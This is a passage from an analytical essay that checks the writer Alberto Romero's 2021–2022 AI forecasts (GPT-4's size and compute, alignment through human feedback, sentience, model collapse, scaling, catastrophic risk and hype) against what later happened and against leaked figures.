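Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For each token, processing it takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The compute-optimal rows below use the token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues tabulated. The last row applies the formula to the rumored 100-trillion-parameter model, assuming it was dense and trained on the same amount of data as GPT-3.

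| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Compute-optimal, GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10^24 | 12 |
| Compute-optimal, Gopher's size | 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 9.9 × 10^24 | 31 |
| The rumored GPT-4 | 100 trillion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10^26 | 571 |

Romero expected GPT-4 to have between 175 and 280 billion parameters. He calculated that a compute-optimal model of that size would need around 5 trillion tokens and 10 to 20 times GPT-3's computation. The token count is right for the middle of his size range, but the computation is too low. It should be 12 to 31 times GPT-3's, and about 23 times for a model trained on 5 trillion tokens. He says he used Gopher's computation "as proxy," which may explain the error. Hoffmann and colleagues list the computation for 175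 and 280 billion parameters as 6.7 and 17.2 times Gopher's, but Gopher had used about 1.8 times as much as GPT-3.

He also read too much into Chinchilla when he summed it up as "Bigger ≠ better." The result concerns how to divide a given amount of computation between model size and training data, and a developer with more computation should still build a larger model. DeepMind's own summary, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), gives the example of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. PaLM beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks because it used about five times the computation, even though a model with 140 billion parameters and more data would have used that computation better. Romero's forecast that GPT-4 would stay near GPT-3's size came from Altman and did not follow from the Chinchilla result.

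A result on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, gave him better support. Microsoft and OpenAI had found a way to tune these settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. With this method, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter version.

### How the forecasts turned out

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, architecture and training computation, citing competition and safety. Readers can therefore check several of Romero's forecasts only against leaks.

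The news outlet Semafor reported one trillion parameters, citing eight anonymous sources. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving startup, described a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, according to an update to The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters*. The fullest account came in July from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them at a time. Details leaked from behind the firm's paywall, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) listed about 1.8 trillion parameters in total and 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of them in use at a time. A repost, *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, adds 55 billion shared parameters, 13 trillion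 tokens (counting repeats) and 2.15 × 10^25 operations.

These figures are consistent with one another. Sixteen experts and the shared part make 1.83 trillion parameters, and two experts and the shared part make 277 billion. Multiplying 6 by 280 billion and 13 trillion gives 2.2 × 10^25 operations. This consistency doesn't prove that the figures are real, because somebody could have calculated some of them from the others. In its database *Compute-intensive models*, the research group Epoch AI uses a similar figure of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about 67 times as many as for GPT-3.

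| Forecast of April 2022 | Basis | What happened | Did OpenAI confirm it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2022, likely July or August | Estimates then current | 14 March 2023 | Yes | Wrong by about seven months |
| 175 to 280 billion parameters | Altman's hint that it wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3 | About 1.8 trillion, with 280 billion in use at a time | No | Probably wrong |
| Much more computation than GPT-3, 10 to 20 times if compute-optimal | Altman's hint; Romero's arithmetic | About 67 times | No | Right direction, multiple too low |
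| Text only | Altman's hint | Accepts images and text, produces text | Yes | Wrong |
| Dense | OpenAI's earlier models; Altman's hint about size | Mixture of experts | No | Probably wrong |
| Better aligned than GPT-3 | InstructGPT; OpenAI's stated aims | Labelers preferred it to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts | Yes | Right by this measure |

Romero's worst mistake was treating GPT-4's size and whether it would be a dense model as one question. He reasoned that since GPT-4 wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3, OpenAI had no use for a mixture of experts. If the leaks are right, his range of 175 to 280 billion parameters roughly matches the number GPT-4 uses on each token but is far too low for the total. He knew that mixtures of experts could grow past a trillion parameters without a matching rise in computation, and he expected them to dominate later generations of models.

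He had also thought mostly about the cost of training. Patel and Wong argue that the cost of running the model afterwards mattered more to OpenAI. A dense model has to load every parameter from memory for every token it writes, and they calculate that a dense model with a trillion parameters couldn't serve a user fast enough even on eight of Nvidia's newest chips. A mixture of experts avoids most of that loading. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Chinchilla's ratio as optimal only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. Because small models are cheap to run, developers now deliberately train them on much more data than the ratio recommends. The leaked figures for GPT-4 give 46 tokens for every parameter in use, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

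Altman's hint about computation was correct, but his hint about text was wrong, and so was his hint about size if the leaks are right. He may have described OpenAI's plans accurately in September 2021, and the plans could have changed later. The Decoder had warned that his remarks were not an official announcement. Romero promised to say which of his forecasts were guesses and which were certainties, and he did attribute the hints to Altman. But he treated them as settled, relying on one insider's informal remarks as he had with Feldman.

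He later became more careful. *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley* (November 2022) reported that several sources expected a release between December and February. GPT-4 came out two weeks after that period ended. When Hotz's leak came out, Romero told readers of The Algorithmic Bridge that it was a rumor and that its named sources didn't work at OpenAI.

In April, Romero called making models ever larger a "tired" practice and thought Altman might be suggesting that the field's scaling efforts were over for now. Those efforts had not ended. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error using a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Altman did agree with Romero that parameter counts were a bad measure of progress. On Fridman's podcast, he compared the race for parameters to the old race for gigahertz in processors.

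### Human feedback and whose values count

Romero's one clear success was his forecast about alignment, the problem of making models follow people's intentions and respect their values. He based it on InstructGPT, which OpenAI had presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. Labelers then compared different outputs, and OpenAI used their preferences as a reward signal to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT model had only 1.3 billion parameters. Romero doesn't mention this result, though it would have helped his case against size.

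He concluded that benchmarks weren't enough and that people's impressions of a model could matter as much. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 support this. The model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions with and without the human-feedback training, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the training's effect.

Romero was wary of calling InstructGPT aligned. It learned to follow instructions whether or not they were well-intended, and its judges were "a very homogeneous group of people," whom he described as OpenAI employees and English speakers. Most were contractors, but he was still right that the group was narrow. He wanted OpenAI to include people of every gender, race, nationality and religion.

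A broader group would make the preferences more representative, but people's values would still conflict, a problem Romero himself raises. If two groups want opposite answers to the same question, a single model trained on both groups' preferences has to give one of them an answer it doesn't want or avoid the question. Altman told Fridman that most people want a model trained to the worldview they already hold. Separate models could provide that, but it would mean giving up on shared values.

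The 70.2% in the table is weak evidence on this. Labelers saw answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, to 5,214 user prompts. They judged whether each answer was what the user would have wanted, without knowing which model wrote it. OpenAI had first removed every prompt with disallowed or sensitive content, which excluded many of the questions on which people's values differ most. GPT-4 was also a stronger model before any human feedback, so the figure doesn't isolate what better alignment training contributed.

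## How the early themes continued in The Algorithmic Bridge

Romero started The Algorithmic Bridge in June 2022 as a side project, with about 700 email addresses he had collected on Medium. By the end of the year it had more than 6,000 free subscribers and over 200 paying ones, and had become his main work, according to his review of the year in The Algorithmic Bridge (2022). In June 2024 he reported there that it had more than 26,000 subscribers and 1,140 paid subscriptions.

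After The Algorithmic Bridge's first year, Romero wrote there that he had left Medium because its algorithm determined, "rather obscurely," whether his readers would find his writing. He spent part of his first summer on the newsletter criticizing the recommendation algorithms of TikTok and other social media. He also returned to the subjects of his Medium essays and shifted his position on several of them.

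### From understanding to sentience

In 2021 Romero saw an "impassable gap" between people and machines that learn only from text. A year later, public debate had moved on to whether such a machine could be conscious. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had told the Washington Post that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and Google had put him on leave.

In *Why 'Is LaMDA Sentient?' Is an Empty Question*, the opening article of The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero wrote that he thought Lemoine was mistaken, but he objected mainly to Lemoine's method. Lemoine had talked with the model and trusted his impression, which nobody could disprove. Romero added that the same objection would apply to someone who had the same conversation and concluded that LaMDA was certainly not sentient.

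He described three barriers to an answer: people trust their own beliefs too much, nobody has defined consciousness precisely enough to measure it, and even with a definition and good tests, people might not be clever enough to interpret the results. To get around the lack of a definition, he suggested copying Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines think with a test of whether they can pass for people in conversation. Researchers could choose measurable traits related to consciousness and compare AI with people on each.

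Romero didn't apply his standard evenly. He called for "a complete and decisive rejection" of claims like Lemoine's but asked nothing similar of people who denied them. One reader called this a Catch-22, since Lemoine was being faulted for lacking a scientific test that nobody had. Romero did cite an argument against sentience from the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who held that language models never acquire an intention to communicate because they learn by observing language, not by exchanging it with others. That may be a good reason for doubt, but it isn't a measurement of consciousness, so it doesn't meet Romero's own standard.

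In November 2022, Romero forecast in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Empathy Crisis* that thousands and then millions of people would come to believe that AI was sentient, whether it was or not. The idea came from the science-fiction author David Brin, who in 2017 predicted a "robotic empathy crisis" within three to five years. Only a few people could use LaMDA, so the public had depended on Lemoine's account, and experts could discredit it. Romero expected that once everyone had such a model on their phone, people would trust their own experience over any expert. He feared they would then campaign for the rights of machines while companies used the apparent sentience of their products to avoid responsibility for harm.

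ChatGPT came out the same month, so he was right about access. The evidence about belief is weaker. Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. People can do that without believing that anyone is listening. First-hand use can also weaken the illusion, because users see the mistakes, a possibility Romero leaves out. His worry has since spread to the industry. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, makes a similar forecast, and in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* he blames developers who deliberately build in the appearance of an inner life.

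Romero was less consistent about whether sentient AI would ever exist. He wrote "I don't know" in the November essay, but said in his December summary of it that such systems "aren't coming." He also had a warmer view of people's bonds with AI. In August 2022 he told the story of a man whom AI helped to grieve, and in *ChatGPT Helped Him Say Goodbye to His Mom* (Romero, 2023) he returned to the idea that AI could partly meet people's need for relationships.

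### Text that fills the internet

Romero developed his 2021 warning about what GPT-3's unchecked text would do to the internet into a series of articles. *How AI Could Be the End of the Internet* (Romero, 2022), published in September, discussed the "dead internet theory," the idea that bots produce most of what is online. He wrote *Generative AI Could Pollute the Internet to Death* (Romero, 2022), published on 28 October, as a reply to Gwern Branwen, whose defense of GPT-3 he had accepted in 2021.

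People who warn of pollution may mean that AI output makes the internet worse for readers, or that it makes future models worse because developers train them on it. Gwern mostly addressed the second worry in *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, an argument he first made in May 2022. He pointed out that developers already had enough data to train good models by very wasteful methods, and could train better models on the same data with better methods. People also select what they post, and since recognizing a good picture is easier than making one, later models learn from those choices which outputs were good. A later model would learn consistent mistakes, such as the misshapen hands drawn by the image generator DALL·E 2, as one more style, which users could ask for or avoid.

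A 2023 research paper gave the opposite view some support. One of its authors explained on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, that training on model output causes "irreversible defects" because the rare parts of the original data disappear. For example, if one item in a thousand is of an unusual kind, a random sample of a thousand items will contain none of that kind about 37% of the time. A model trained only on such a sample cannot produce the unusual kind, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

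Gwern (2025) objected in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that the word "only" matters. Developers never throw away all their human data and train on random output alone, and if they keep the original data, the unusual items stay in it. But Scientific American reported that Ilia Shumailov, another author of the paper, didn't see a return to older data as a solution, partly because there may not be enough of it. Gwern's point about selection also depends on people reading what they post, and anyone who publishes AI text in bulk selects very little. Still, models kept improving after 2023 while AI text spread, which counts against the strong form of the worry about training.

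None of this answers Romero's most clearly stated worry, which was about readers. In September 2022 he feared an internet where people couldn't distinguish human work from AI work and their "shared reality" slowly disappeared. Gwern had a related worry that when anyone can easily produce excellent work, attention becomes scarce, and a new style may get lost among everything else before it finds an audience.

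Romero's forecast on this point has held up well. In May 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison recommended an article by the journalist Jason Koebler on how AI writing had become impossible to avoid and exhausting to filter. Willison (2026) quoted Koebler as preferring the term "Zombie Internet" because people and bots are mixed together and many of the people use AI to talk to other people. Romero had reached a similar view by September 2025, when he gave "Wherever I Go ChatGPT Follows Me" the subtitle "The internet is not dead, we're just lynching it." He kept his complaint about AI text but put more of the blame on the people who use it.

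Romero himself had used a picture from the image generator Midjourney at the top of his pollution essay, with the caption "Digital pollution." In 2024 he stopped using AI images in the newsletter and wrote that he had been "a hypocrite" for criticizing writers who published with ChatGPT while making excuses for his own illustrations.

### The brain as a guide

Romero developed his 2021 argument from the brain most fully in *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge in October 2022. He was defending a paper in which scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun called for more research at the border of neuroscience and AI. Early in the essay, he limited the title's claim to attempts to build AGI. He thought GPT-3 was fine as it was for people who wanted help writing tweets.

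The usual objection is that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. The paper replied that aeronautical engineers don't aim at "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers do aim at human-level intelligence. Others pointed out that the Wright brothers had studied birds. Romero thought a researcher could still answer both replies by saying that AI had already borrowed enough from biology.

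He therefore added an argument he considered stronger. Engineers could depart from the design of birds because they had aerodynamics, a theory that covers wings of every kind. No comparable theory explains intelligence in both brains and machines. Until one exists, he argued, AI should develop alongside neuroscience, and trying to reach human-level intelligence with benchmarks, trial and error and more computing power was "a fool's errand."

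The history of flight supports him less than he thought. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft had propellers and wings that didn't flap, but Ludwig Prandtl didn't publish his theory of how such wings produce lift until 1918. Engineers stopped imitating birds through some measurement and a lot of trial and error, before much of the theory existed. A theory of intelligence would surely help, but the example doesn't show that AI researchers need one first.

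Romero also exaggerated how little artificial neurons had changed. He quoted his claim from an earlier article that at this basic level deep learning "hasn’t changed a bit" since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described their model in 1943. But their neuron was a logic device that is either on or off, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) explains. Modern artificial neurons are not limited to two states, as Romero made clear in his 2021 essay.

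His 2024 comment that the argument was "directionally correct" is easier to defend than "doomed," because researchers still hope to learn from the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect neuroscience and AI, and Quanta Magazine suggests that the brain's variety of cells could show how to improve AI. Studying the brain might help even if AI can succeed without it.

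### The end of very large models

Romero's criticism of "bigger is better" in April 2022 rested mainly on DeepMind's Chinchilla result. In October he extended it to hardware, economics and politics in *Ultra-Large AI Models Are Over*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge. He began by qualifying the title, saying that he expected larger models to appear eventually but thought companies had good reasons not to make size a main research goal.

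Romero noted that in the six months since Google released PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, nobody had released a larger model. This was weak evidence that models had stopped growing, because the previous largest on his own list, one from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion, had also led for six months before PaLM passed it. Five months after his essay, OpenAI released GPT-4, which has more than three times as many parameters as PaLM if the leaks are right.

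Romero argued that users were still discovering how to prompt GPT-3, so companies didn't yet know what their existing models could do. That was a fair reason to study those models, though it didn't show that larger ones would be no better. He also wrote that GPT-3 was good enough for most purposes and that consumers wouldn't notice the improvement from a larger model. Labelers preferred GPT-4 even to the improved GPT-3.5, which suggests that consumers would notice, although size wasn't the only difference between the two models.

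The weakest part is a calculation of the brain's size in parameters. Romero multiplied 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each to get 10^15 synapses. He then multiplied by 100, because studies had found real neurons to be about 100 times as complex as artificial ones, and arrived at 10^17 parameters. He called this 500,000 times the largest model in existence. It is about 185,000 times the size of PaLM, and he seems to have used a model of roughly GPT-3's size instead. Multiplying by 100 may also count some things twice, since part of a neuron's complexity lies in how it combines signals from its synapses. Nobody has shown that a machine needs to match the brain's size to match its abilities.

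In April 2023 Sam Altman appeared to agree with Romero when he said that ever-bigger language models were not the future (Meyer 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). But a pause in building bigger models can also have a practical cause, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points to the supply of computing power. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would need ten times more capacity each year, which one researcher called unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require about five times more each year, which might be feasible.

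Romero returned to the subject in December 2024, when newspapers were reporting that the gains from scaling had leveled off. In *AI Companies Have Lost the Mandate of Heaven* (2024), he noted that his article "GPTs Are Maxed Out" had come before most of that coverage. That year he also conceded ground to the believers in scale, but he did not give up his position.

### Musk's fears and the order of priorities

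In late September 2022, Romero set out his view of catastrophic risk in *Why Elon Musk’s Fear of AI Is Misguided*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge. Musk had for years called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Romero agreed that the field was moving too fast for anyone to examine the dangers properly and that governments should regulate it, and he accepted that AI might threaten humanity. In his December review, he wrote that Musk's fears weren't wrong but "simply not urgent enough" to come first.

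He was most concerned with harm already under way. He listed lost jobs, recommendation algorithms that shape what people believe, biased systems that discriminate against minorities, deliberate misuse and misinformation. He valued people suffering now above "the illusion of a distant glorious future," and he thought people like Musk cared more about trillions of possible descendants.

This misses the simplest reason to worry about a catastrophe, which is that it would also kill people alive today. Its urgency depends on how likely it is and how soon it could come. Romero rightly criticized Musk for being vague about both. But he also wrote that nobody knows what will happen with AI, and described the threats as possibly "centuries far in the future." If nobody knows, he had no better grounds for calling them distant than Musk had for calling them close. He mentioned a survey in which one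 in three researchers on language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, but it didn't change his priorities.

Within weeks he was using the same risk as one of his own arguments against very large models. He wrote that if AGI turned out to have bad goals, it might be too late to do anything about it. He also criticized AI developers who feared this outcome but built larger models anyway. They reasoned that progress was inevitable and that careful people should therefore get there first, but by acting on this belief they helped make it inevitable. This is a good objection, although the other companies would have continued if a single one had stopped.

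In January 2023, Romero wrote in *4 Optimistic Takes on the Future of AI* that he did not think AI would inevitably bring ruin (Romero, 2023). This was compatible with his earlier view, since he had never called catastrophe certain or impossible. Later that year he wrote about a "missing piece" in Geoffrey Hinton's new fear of existential risk.

### Hype and the promise of optimism

Romero's first reason for leaving the industry had been hype. In September 2022, he tried to explain the source of that hype in *AI Is a Celebrity Technology*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge. He wrote that AI, like celebrities, gets more attention than its value justifies. In his view, this is because its goals are enormous, it raises questions about what people are, films have taught everyone to imagine it, and it now works better than ever before.

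The last item marks a change from 2021, when he mostly saw hype as covering up failure. It also weakens his case, since a technology that works deserves some of the attention it gets, and he never estimates how much value AI provides. He was more convincing about the effects of hype, such as companies adding AI where they don't need it and news outlets exaggerating to get clicks until readers stop paying attention. He warned that investors could lose interest and bring on another AI winter.

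Romero also wrote headlines for this market. His first viral newsletter article, "BLOOM Is the Most Important AI Model of the Decade," drew 80,000 views across platforms. In December he admitted that BLOOM, a free language model built by volunteers and researchers, hadn't performed especially well, but he stood by the headline for social and political reasons. The article that brought in the most subscribers that year, about 800, was a collection of rumors about GPT-4.

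In June 2023 Romero wrote that he had established himself as "anti-hype" and could now let out his "long-jailed optimism." He didn't promise to stop criticizing, and by August he was again attacking "the absurdity of AI hype" in *The LK-99 Superconductor Buzz Has Exposed the Trap* (Romero, 2023). A year later he planned to write less about Altman and wrote that the best criticism might be "to not criticize him at all."

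Under that plan, Romero (2025) still wrote *‘The Gentle Singularity’ If Sam Altman Were Candid*, a June essay about the hidden message in one of Altman's own. He opened it by admitting that he was getting used to seeing OpenAI's model o3 outdo people. He still distrusted those who sell AI but had largely dropped his low opinion of what it can do. Three months later he published an essay about an older optimism "that’s nowhere to be found today."
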